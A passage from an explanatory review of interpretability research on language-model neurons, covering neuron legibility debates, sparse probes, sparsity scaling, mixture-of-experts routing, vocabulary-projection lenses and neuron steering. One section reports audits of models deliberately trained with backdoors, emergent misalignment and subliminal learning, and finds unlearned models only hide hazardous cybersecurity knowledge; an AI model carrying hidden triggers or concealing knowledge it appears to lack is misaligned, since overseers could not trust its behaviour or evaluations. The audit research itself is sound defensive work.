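Other critics doubt that clean neurons would change much even if Cammarata is right about them. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disputes the claim that most neurons are readable. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* paraphrases him more mildly, saying he finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture of interpretability.

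According to the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the hard problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside top models. Hilton thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

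Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right. A list of what 1.6 million neurons respond to would leave out how they work together, which is most of what explains a behaviour. In Llama, for example, only the combined output of the addition neurons identifies the answer. Cammarata says that what he announced is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

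The evidence so far supports the critics on this point. The tasks researchers have used neurons to explain, such as verb agreement, state capitals and sums, are simple and have short answers. Even there, Feucht and colleagues could not say how the model turns 14 into February. The companion study's simulation test does not address the problem, because it measures the repair of damage from one neuron at a time. An answer may depend on hundreds of neurons, and small errors in their descriptions could add up. A more direct test of the critics' objection would replace all of those neurons' activations with simulated ones at once and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

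Defenders can reply that neurons already have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, with no extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These uses don't require a full account of how a model reaches an answer, so they are a stronger reply to Potts than to Hilton.

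### Twenty-seven neurons out of 3,072

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reached a far less optimistic conclusion about a much smaller model. Balogh used 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia to examine the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Balogh named 27 of the neurons and classified the remaining 3,040 or so as entangled.

The 27 neurons seem to act as a kind of control system. Seven "consensus" neurons each fire on more than three quarters of tokens, and each tracks a different property of ordinary text. When at least five of them fire, which happens on 89 percent of tokens, the block on average slightly lowers the probability of the correct next token. When four or fewer fire, the block raises that probability.

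The other 20 form what Balogh calls an exception handler. One of them, neuron 2123, fires strongly on 11.3 percent of tokens, typically on fragments of words, where the model cannot yet predict what comes next. On those tokens, 2123 and four other neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". Another ten suppress wrong candidates, and the last five respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.

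These named neurons account for only a little of what the block does. Setting all 20 to zero raised the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by just 2.1 percent, and setting neuron 2123 alone to zero changed it by less than 0.1 percent. Balogh therefore treats that neuron as indicating what the others are doing, not controlling them.

Balogh tested whether the unnamed neurons hold facts by adding up their contributions on 160 fill-in-the-blank prompts and checking where the right answer ranked. The right answer was in the top ten on only 18 prompts, mainly those with few possible answers, such as "300,000 km per", where the answer is "second". On a prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that this block mostly strengthens or weakens candidates that attention has already supplied.

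That finding concerns what thousands of neurons do together. One of them could have a clear function, such as promoting units of measurement, even though their summed output does not produce the name of a capital. The test is therefore weak evidence that descriptions of single neurons would fail. Balogh's proposal to use SAEs on the 3,040 neurons may be premature.

The last layer of GPT-2 Small is also unusual. Balogh found no comparable control system in the other eleven layers, and Shilov and colleagues left out Llama's last two layers because the important contributions there came from more neurons at once. But Cammarata found InceptionV1 legible at every size he tried, and if his hypothesis is general, small language models should be legible too. Describing all 3,040 neurons to check this would cost about $140 at the 4.6 cents per neuron that Transluce paid.

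## How many neurons a model uses as it grows

Most of the evidence so far comes from one model at a time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is nearly 300 times the size of GPT-2 Small, but the two models also differ in design and training, and researchers tested them in different ways. Comparing them therefore can't show how size affects neurons. Measuring that effect requires running the same test on models of several sizes.

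Researchers have found that as models grow, the number of neurons needed to recognise a particular property of the text falls on average, while the number a model needs on each token to predict well rises.

### Recognising a feature from k neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied the first question in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. The models were all trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers chose over 100 features, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a word is a verb, and whether a named person is an athlete. They tested how well a simple classifier could detect each feature from only k neurons in one layer.

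The classifier is called a k-sparse probe. It computes

s = b + Σ wᵢ aᵢ

where the sum covers at most k neurons and aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. Training sets b and the weights wᵢ, and the probe predicts that the feature is present when s is above zero. The researchers measured its F1 score on new text. If a probe with one neuron does about as well as a probe with 256, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature.

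Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form 134 million pairs and far more groups of three. To compare models, Gurnee and colleagues started with a probe on 256 neurons, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained the probe until one neuron was left.

A probe's result also depends on the examples that lack the feature. A probe that separates politicians' names from random words could be using a neuron that responds to any person, and one that separates politicians from other people could be using a neuron that responds to anything political. Neither neuron would be specific to politicians, so a high score is only a reason to look at the neuron more closely.

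### A neuron for French

As they expected, Gurnee and colleagues found dedicated neurons for features that describe a whole passage. Their examples include neurons for French, for US patent documents and for the programming language Go. The Go neuron, in the 1-billion-parameter model, fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that also use it. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting the matching kind of text and hardly affected its predictions on other text.

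The researchers still did not claim to have proved that these neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron also activates on French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments. A neuron could also have a second meaning so rare that researchers would have to search billions of tokens to find it.

Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons and may well spread its processing of French across many of them. If so, describing its French neuron would explain much less of how it processes French, even if the description were just as accurate.

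### Mixed neurons in the early layers

The early layers looked very different. Gurnee and colleagues searched them for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "social security", which mean something different from the separate words. For each of 21 phrases, they found neurons that fired on the phrase but not when either word appeared in other combinations. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases.

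One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and also to the fragment "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on part of a German word beginning "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

A model can still identify a phrase by combining several such neurons. Suppose that "social security" gives each of three neurons an activation of 3, and that every other phrase activates only one of them, to at most 5. No single neuron can identify "social security", because other phrases can activate it more strongly. But the three activations add up to 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for any other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons that work roughly like this. Their summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from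 the other word combinations in the data.

Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at any given token. The pentagon example failed when two non-neighbouring features were active together, which cannot happen here. The early layers also had the large input weights and strongly negative biases that theory predicts for superposition. This is evidence against Linsefors's view that MLP neurons are not in superposition, at least for the first quarter or so of the layers in these fairly small, ungated models.

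Single neurons still detected the phrases better than random combinations of neurons did, so the features were not spread evenly over all directions. Shone and Dunlap list the study among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons, but it contains evidence both for and against that move.

### Features that split

On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons as models grew. For parts of speech and two-word phrases, model size made little difference. For some of the simplest features, which depend only on the characters in a token, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

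Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. Larger models learn rarer features, some of which get their own neurons only once a model is big enough. Larger models can also split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and internet posts that use capitals for emphasis. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons, even though each one is more specific and probably easier to describe.

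The number of neurons in a probe is therefore an imperfect guide to how clean those neurons are. A model might represent a living female footballer with three clean neurons, one each for being alive, being female and football. A probe would need all three, just as it needed three mixed neurons for "social security".

The probes also select the best neurons for a feature that someone has already named. With 43 times as many neurons to choose from, the best one is likely to be better even if the typical neuron is no clearer. Some properties still required many neurons. A probe needed about 1,024 to tell true statements from false ones with 90 percent accuracy, and the researchers suspect that it was detecting unexpected words rather than falsehood.

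### From 14,000 to 286,000

Even if every feature had its own neuron, a model might still need a great many neurons at once. inneratom-ai measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLP blocks, and six were mixtures of experts. inneratom-ai repeated a test that Tigges and colleagues had run on a single model, zeroing all but the strongest activations on each token. It measured the share of neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had found.

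The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and had to keep 37.9 percent of them, or 14,000. The largest has 1,333,248 and had to keep 21.5 percent, or 286,000. The total grew 36-fold while the share fell to 57 percent of its earlier value, so the number of neurons needed per token grew by a factor of

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

The same thing happened in the other three dense families. Their smallest and largest models are closer in size, so the last column shows the estimated growth for a tenfold increase in parameters, assuming a steady rate within each family.

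| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth | Growth per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.7× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.8× |

The number of neurons a model needs grows more slowly than its size in every model family, but the rate varies a lot between families. Size isn't the only factor, since the Granite model with 2 billion parameters needs more neurons than the OLMo model with 7 billion.

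A limit of 2.9 percent is also slightly stricter for a better model. It allows a small model's loss to rise by 0.087 from 3.0, but a large model's loss to rise by only 0.058 from 2.0. Some of the growth in the table may come from this difference.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern earlier, using a different test, in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. Ignoring signs, they kept the largest activations in each layer until these made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total activation. They then looked for the largest share they could remove while the model kept 99 percent of its average accuracy on nine sets of questions. The counts below are the remaining share multiplied by the number of neurons.

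| Gemma 3 model | Total neurons | Share needed | Neurons needed per token | Same, after training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 179,712 | 49.8% | 89,000 | 90,000 |
| 4B | 348,160 | 41.4% | 144,000 | 129,000 |
| 12B | 737,280 | 30.5% | 225,000 | 157,000 |
| 27B | 1,333,248 | 25.9% | 345,000 | 213,000 |

The number of neurons used rises 3.9-fold in the original models and 2.4-fold in the versions trained to follow instructions. In the largest model, that extra training cuts the number by more than a third, so it depends on training as well as size. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the share of neurons a model needs varies considerably between sets of questions, which an average doesn't show.

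Both studies ranked neurons by the size of their activations. But a neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector, so a neuron with a small activation may matter more than one with a large activation. A better ranking might therefore find a smaller set of neurons that works equally well.

### What the router contributes

Mixtures of experts need separate treatment because the router determines which tokens each neuron receives. Their neurons often seem unusually specific to single concepts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used k-sparse probes for 58 concepts in 12 models and found that a single neuron in an expert often did nearly as well as a larger group. Single neurons in dense models did worse. A mixture of experts that uses 1 billion parameters per token even beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. The advantage was larger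 in models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts.

Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They acknowledge that the router had already partly sorted the tokens, which can raise the scores considerably. If half the tokens in a sample have the concept, a probe that always predicts that the concept is present has an F1 score of 0.67. If the router sends an expert nine tokens with the concept for every one without it, the same probe scores 0.95, although it uses no information from the neurons. The researchers also reported the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave mixtures of experts more chances to score well.

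inneratom-ai tested the router's contribution more directly. A neuron counted as selective if its strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. inneratom-ai then replaced the router's groups with groups made by k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar vectors together. In two mixtures of experts, the neurons looked almost as selective within these groups.

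This makes sense if the groups contain only a few kinds of token. In a group of mostly closing brackets, even a neuron that responds to nothing in particular will have most of its strongest activations on closing brackets.

inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The result may not carry over, because in that model the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Researchers also disagree about what routers generally sort by. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites some studies that link experts to subject areas and others that link routing to the token itself. Herbst and colleagues think that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

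The router is part of the model. A neuron in an expert has no effect on tokens the router sends elsewhere, so a description of the neuron doesn't need to cover them. But a full explanation then has to include why the router sent a token to that expert, and clean neurons in a mixture of experts are weaker evidence that neurons in dense models are clean.

The count for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on whether it includes the shared expert. Tigges and colleagues exclude it and report 7.8 percent (320 of 4,096 neurons). When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18 percent. That is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons, all kept, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 percent.

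That calculation counts every neuron in the shared expert as necessary, so it overestimates how many the model needs. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12 percent was enough to stay within the same limit. That 12 percent, about 550 neurons per layer, is the better figure to compare with the largest Gemma 3 model's 21.5 percent, or 4,600 per layer. A mixture of experts can therefore use far fewer neurons on each token than a dense model of similar size, although it has many more that it might use on the next token.

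### Reading 286,000 descriptions

At ten seconds per description, a person would need about 39 hours to read the descriptions of the neurons used for one token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and about 20 working weeks in the largest. An AI could read them much faster. At 20 tokens each, the largest model's 286,000 descriptions come to 5.7 million tokens, which would cost between 57 cents and $57 at the prices used earlier for describing neurons. The next token would use many of the same neurons, so the cost of explaining a whole answer could grow more slowly than its length. But the AI would still have to work out how the neurons combine, and it would probably need to group them first, as *ADAG* does with much smaller circuits.

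Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than a model needs to process a token. In Szatkowski and colleagues' test, the original Llama 3.1 8B needed about 221,000 neurons per token, but Arora and colleagues explained its choice between "has" and "have" with about 200 neurons across a whole prompt.

Differences between the tests help to explain this gap. Choosing between two verb forms is a small part of predicting text. To keep its loss low, a model must also give sensible probabilities to thousands of other tokens, in every kind of passage. Arora and colleagues also selected neurons by their effect on one particular choice, rather than by the size of their activations.

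The count also depends on how the neurons outside the circuit are treated. Arora and colleagues held them at their average activations, whereas the tests of loss and accuracy set the discarded neurons to zero. Zeroing a neuron can do damage just by removing a constant signal, as Yavuz found with questions about capital cities, so a neuron can count as necessary even though it carries no information about the text. Repeating the count with averages instead of zeros would show how many of the 286,000 neurons are needed only because they supply a constant.

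The count that matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why a model produced "have" can start with the 200 neurons and ignore most of the rest. But when researchers check a model for behaviour nobody has anticipated, they have no particular answer to trace, so they cannot narrow the list in advance.

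## What a neuron adds to the model's output

A neuron's output vector, w, is the same on every token, so researchers can study it without any input text. Most of the descriptions discussed so far come from the text that activates a neuron. Since 2025, several groups have instead used w to work out which words it makes the model more likely to produce. Some neurons that respond to a confusing mixture of texts look much simpler when described by those words.

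### Turning a vector into words

A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the stream after the last layer with a fixed vector for that token. These vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, form the unembedding matrix, W_U. If we ignore the final normalising step, the dot product of w with a token's vector is therefore the neuron's direct effect on that token's score, per unit of activation. Researchers call this calculation projecting w onto the vocabulary.

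In an invented example with a two-dimensional stream, w is (2, −1).

| Token | Token's vector | Dot product with w | Change in score, activation 3 | Change in score, activation −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| lake | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 | +5.4 | −5.4 |
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| desert | (−0.8, 0.6) | −2.2 | −6.6 | +6.6 |

The neuron promotes "river" and "lake" when its activation is positive and "desert" when its activation is negative, so anyone reading the token list has to know which sign is relevant. The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has negative activations when it promotes its tokens, so those tokens are at the bottom of the list for w.

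A projection takes one matrix multiplication, whereas Transluce's pipeline used about 111,000 input tokens per neuron. But the projection covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output and leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. It also assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing halfway through the model as at the end. The logit lens, an older method that applies W_U to the stream in a middle layer, makes the same assumption.

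### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced a method that takes later layers into account, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Let h_ℓ be the stream after layer ℓ at one token, and h_final the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. A small change in h_ℓ changes h_final by roughly that change multiplied by a matrix of rates, called the Jacobian. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts and many pairs of tokens:

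J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

For a neuron in layer ℓ, the scores of all the tokens are then

scores = W_U J_ℓ w

Leaving out J_ℓ gives the ordinary projection.

Averaging separates what a vector usually means from what the model does with it in one context. Suppose a vector stands for Texas, and 5 of the 1,000 prompts ask for the capital of a state. On those 5, adding the vector raises the score of "Austin" by 4. On the other 995, it raises the score of "Texas" by 1. The averages are 0.995 for "Texas" and 0.02 for "Austin", so the J-lens gives "Texas".

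That description of the vector is right, but it would not explain the answer to a question about the capital. In the circuit that Arora and colleagues traced from Dallas to Austin, the Texas neurons mattered because later components used the state to find its capital. Reading w can help someone understand such a neuron, but they would still have to trace the circuit.

The J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions can handle some longer phrases. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, its readings are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. If that holds for Llama 3.1 8B, the problem affects about 150,000 neurons. The evidence for polysemantic neurons is also strongest in these early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models that responded to many unrelated phrases.

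Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to token positions with very noisy gradients, which count as much as any others in the average. Their J++ lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and changes how the backward pass computes gradients, an improvement adopted from an earlier variant called the R-lens. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than either earlier lens. Because it still uses a single matrix per layer, researchers could apply it to neurons' output vectors in the same way.

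### Describing causes and effects

A list of promoted tokens can be the basis for a written description. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in a vector's vocabulary projection. In a second method, they held a unit's activation at a high value while the model processed 32 short random prompts, and gave GPT-4o mini the tokens whose scores changed most. They compared both kinds of description with descriptions based on text that activates the unit.

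The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation, which would happen about half the time with a useless description. For the output test, the researchers held the unit at several high values while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random units, and another language model had to pick the set of continuations that matched the description. Random guesses would be correct a third of the time.

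On 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the descriptions had the following pass rates on the input test:

| Basis of the description | Input test passed |
|---|---|
| Activating text, best of many candidates (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% |
| Activating text | 85.6% |
| Tokens that change when the neuron is held high | 74.0% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% |

A projection contains no information about when the neuron fires, so 71.2 percent is surprisingly good. Many neurons probably promote words related to the text that activates them. On the output test, descriptions based on effects generally did better than those based on activating text. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results overall, although Choi and colleagues' descriptions did slightly better on inputs.

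One feature in the study shows why it helps to describe both inputs and outputs. It activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes the concept of war, which a description of its inputs alone would leave out. A description of only its outputs would suggest armies. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

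### Several concepts in one set of weights

A single vector may still combine several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a way to separate them without running any text through the model. They look for directions that affect a few tokens strongly and the rest very little, which they measure by kurtosis. If z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary,

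kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If a vector raised the scores of one in every thousand tokens by the same amount and left the others unchanged, the kurtosis would be about 998.

High kurtosis seems to be a sign of a clear concept. Other researchers had already identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote a single concept. The median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95 percent in OLMo.

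The method starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and rotates it to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens that stand out most and starts again, so that the next search finds something else. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each vector and called the results vocabulary channels. They applied the method to the gate and output vectors of randomly chosen neurons, 100 from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two layers in Gemma 2 2B.

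The researchers tested the channels from the gate vectors by having a language model describe each channel and write 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. In layer 18 of Llama, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the non-matching ones for 71 percent of channels. The best comparison method, which used SAE features closely aligned with the neuron's weights, reached 49 percent, and a random baseline reached 25 percent. In layer 4 of Gemma, channels scored only 46 percent, compared with 34 percent for the SAE features. Removing a single channel from a neuron's weights could suppress one of the neuron's responses or effects while mostly preserving the others.

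Combining the descriptions of a neuron's channels also produced better descriptions of the whole neuron. In direct comparisons, these won two to three times as often as either descriptions like Transluce's or descriptions that used both activating text and a vocabulary projection.

The researchers chose to run 50 rounds, and several channels may belong to one broader concept, so the number of rounds does not show how many meanings a neuron has. The method also searches for directions that resemble groups of words, so it is expected to find channels that do. The tests on new text are better evidence that the neuron uses these channels.

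If the gate vector mixes two concepts, the gate can open for one concept in one text and for the other elsewhere. But the neuron adds the whole output vector w whenever it fires, so if w contains two concepts, the neuron adds both at once.

### The same "John" for two reasons

Shone and Dunlap got their figure of about 1 percent or fewer by measuring how often that happens. They used the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

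The "John" neuron shows how this result can hold even when so many descriptions are confusing. Its prompts about John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel have little in common except that "John" comes next. The neuron is in layer 28 of 32, so earlier layers could already have computed the next word. It may respond to their output indicating that "John" is likely, or to separate cues for the tool and the Gospel. Either way, it adds the same vector for both topics, and the next word is the same. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron may be similar, since its function seemed unrelated until investigators noticed that "boat" was about to come next.

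The 1 percent is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, but could still amount to many neurons in a single prediction. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 221,000 neurons on each token, by Szatkowski and colleagues' measure. If the sampled cases are typical, 1 percent of those would be more than 2,000 neurons.

Counting only what a neuron adds at one moment also leaves out differences between its poles. The neuron in the table promotes words for water on one text and "desert" on another, but never both at once, so it could have two separate functions without counting as a mixture of two concepts. A vector with no recognisable meaning would not count as a mixture either, so a low rate of mixtures does not by itself show that most neurons have a clear meaning.

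A word can also be too ambiguous to identify a concept. In these prompts, the single token "John" can refer to the apostle or to a password cracker. This hardly matters if the model only has to produce the name, but a later layer may have to use information about who or what the name refers to. The J-lens gives the same word whether or not the vector distinguishes the two. Earlier work on polysemantic neurons had the opposite problem, because shared spellings could make a neuron appear to respond to several concepts.

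### Moving an output to another layer

Another objection to explaining models through neurons is that models seem to represent concepts differently in each layer. If every layer had its own coordinates, a vector that meant "John" in layer 28 might mean nothing in layer 20. Researchers would then have to translate between layers before they could tell whether two neurons had the same function.

Moving a neuron's output to another layer directly tests whether its meaning depends on the layer. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. The transformer's design gives some reason to expect this, because whatever a neuron adds in layer 10 is still in the residual stream at layer 20 unless another component cancels it. Later layers therefore benefit if outputs from different depths use the same directions.

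This can be consistent with the J-lens, which exists partly because directions change between layers, if those changes are gradual. A moved vector could have much the same main effect even if its direction has shifted enough to spoil a ranking of every word in the vocabulary. The stream as a whole can also look different from one layer to the next because the model is representing different concepts, even if the direction for each concept stays the same.

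Shared directions would make groups of neurons easier to find. Shilov and colleagues needed millions of prompts to discover groups such as the nine neurons, each in a different layer, that help the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". If output vectors mean nearly the same thing in every layer, researchers could look for neurons with similar vectors before running any text. They would still need to run text to check whether the neurons fire together.

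### Facts with several paths

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it. They conclude that a model recalls a fact through several paths, which researchers can interpret even though no single neuron contains the fact.

When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", some neurons might promote "Paris" directly while others add "France" or "tower", which later layers use to reach the same answer. Switching off one of these paths would leave the others in place. A list of these neurons would be long, but easier to understand than a list of neurons for unrelated things that happened to add up to "Paris".

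However, a related concept is not necessarily part of the fact. Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia. Neurons for Australia, capital cities and government would all be related to the question, whether the model answered "Canberra" or, wrongly, "Sydney". To read the fact from the neurons, a researcher would have to identify what makes the model favour one city over the other. A good test would be to predict the model's answer from the neurons alone, including when the answer is wrong.

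Anthropic's summary of the J-lens research gives another reason for caution. Researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, the part of its internal state made up of a few strong J-lens directions at a time. Claude could still recall simple facts and use correct grammar, but it lost its more complex reasoning. At least in Claude, then, much of the machinery for simple facts seems to work without the concepts that the J-lens reveals best. Readable neurons might therefore account for only part of how a model recalls a fact. This doesn't contradict Shone and Dunlap, because a neuron can promote a recognisable word without relying on the J-space.

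### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to the stream to change a model's behaviour. A neuron already adds its own output vector to the stream, in an amount that depends on the context. This suggests that researchers can use the neuron's activation as a detector and its output vector as a steering vector.

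A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens reading. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They would therefore be most useful against a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples of it. Someone still has to name the harm, though, and an inaccurate description could lead to the wrong neuron.

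The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, tested this kind of steering on all 442,368 MLP neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It added each neuron's output vector to the residual stream, once with its original sign and once with the sign reversed, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" Adding the vector of neuron 271 in layer 7 with its original sign produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, or 3.9 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

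The creators first added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector in that layer, which is a very strong push, and tried weaker pushes if the reply was incoherent. The replies show what a large change in one direction can do, which may have little to do with the neuron's normal role. Adding equally long vectors in random directions would help separate the effects of a large change from the neuron's normal role.

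The replies could also change for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Under strong pushes, about a third changed when the only difference was which prompts were processed in the same batch. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 retested appeared again. The study used a single question, and a language model assigned all the labels.

### Before and after finetuning

Neurons have a practical advantage over SAE features when researchers compare a finetuned model, one trained further for a particular purpose, with the original. Both models have the same neurons in the same positions, so researchers can compare the neurons one by one. An SAE is trained separately from the model and might need retraining after finetuning, and the features of the old and new SAEs might not match.

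Shone and Dunlap made this comparison in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes broader misbehaviour. Still others showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data.

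They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. An auditor could therefore start from existing descriptions of the original model and look for neurons whose weights have changed. Shone and Dunlap developed methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights, so the auditor does not have to guess the prompt that triggers it. This partly solves the problem of looking for behaviour nobody has anticipated, but it requires access to the original model. These models also contained a planted behaviour, whereas in an ordinary finetuned model an auditor would have to separate harmful changes from many harmless ones.

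They used the same comparison to study unlearning, which is training intended to make a model forget something. They examined public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A lower test score does not show which of these happened, because a model does badly in either case.

Shone and Dunlap compare some of these methods to a backdoor. Roughly, the model learns to behave differently when a forbidden subject comes up, while the facts remain in its weights. Their results on fact recall suggest one possible reason. If the model can recall a fact through several paths, training would have to change many neurons to remove it, but might be able to block the answer by changing fewer.

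### An answer or a new definition

The usual definition of polysemanticity, which *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also uses, does not depend on what a neuron adds to the stream. The "John" neuron is polysemantic by that definition, so Shone and Dunlap have partly changed the question. Tigges and colleagues made a similar choice when they sorted a neuron's activations by circuit instead of by topic. Neither result can be compared directly with older counts based on activating text.

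Neurons are also bound to look simpler when described by their outputs than by their inputs, because a neuron can respond to many different texts but can only add or subtract one vector.

The test can still detect an important kind of polysemanticity. In the example from Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron fires for both A and B, which predict different next tokens. To help with both predictions, the neuron's output vector has to make both tokens more likely, so the neuron adds two unrelated concepts whenever it fires. If language models often shared neurons in this way, Shone and Dunlap should have found many such vectors, at least in the layers where the J-lens works well. The low rate they found is evidence against this kind of sharing. It is weaker evidence against superposition that spreads each feature over many neurons, because one neuron's contribution to several features might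 not resemble any recognisable words.

A consistent output also makes connections between neurons easier to understand. Two neurons with five meanings each have 25 possible relations between them, but only five if the first neuron always adds the same concept, however many kinds of text activate it.

How much the inputs still matter depends on how the neuron is used. Suppose a neuron adds "kill" both in tutorials on stopping a computer program and in threats against a person. Someone tracing why the model produced "kill" could describe the neuron's contribution with that one word. Someone using it to detect threats would get false alarms from the tutorials, and would have to look at the text that activates the neuron to see why.
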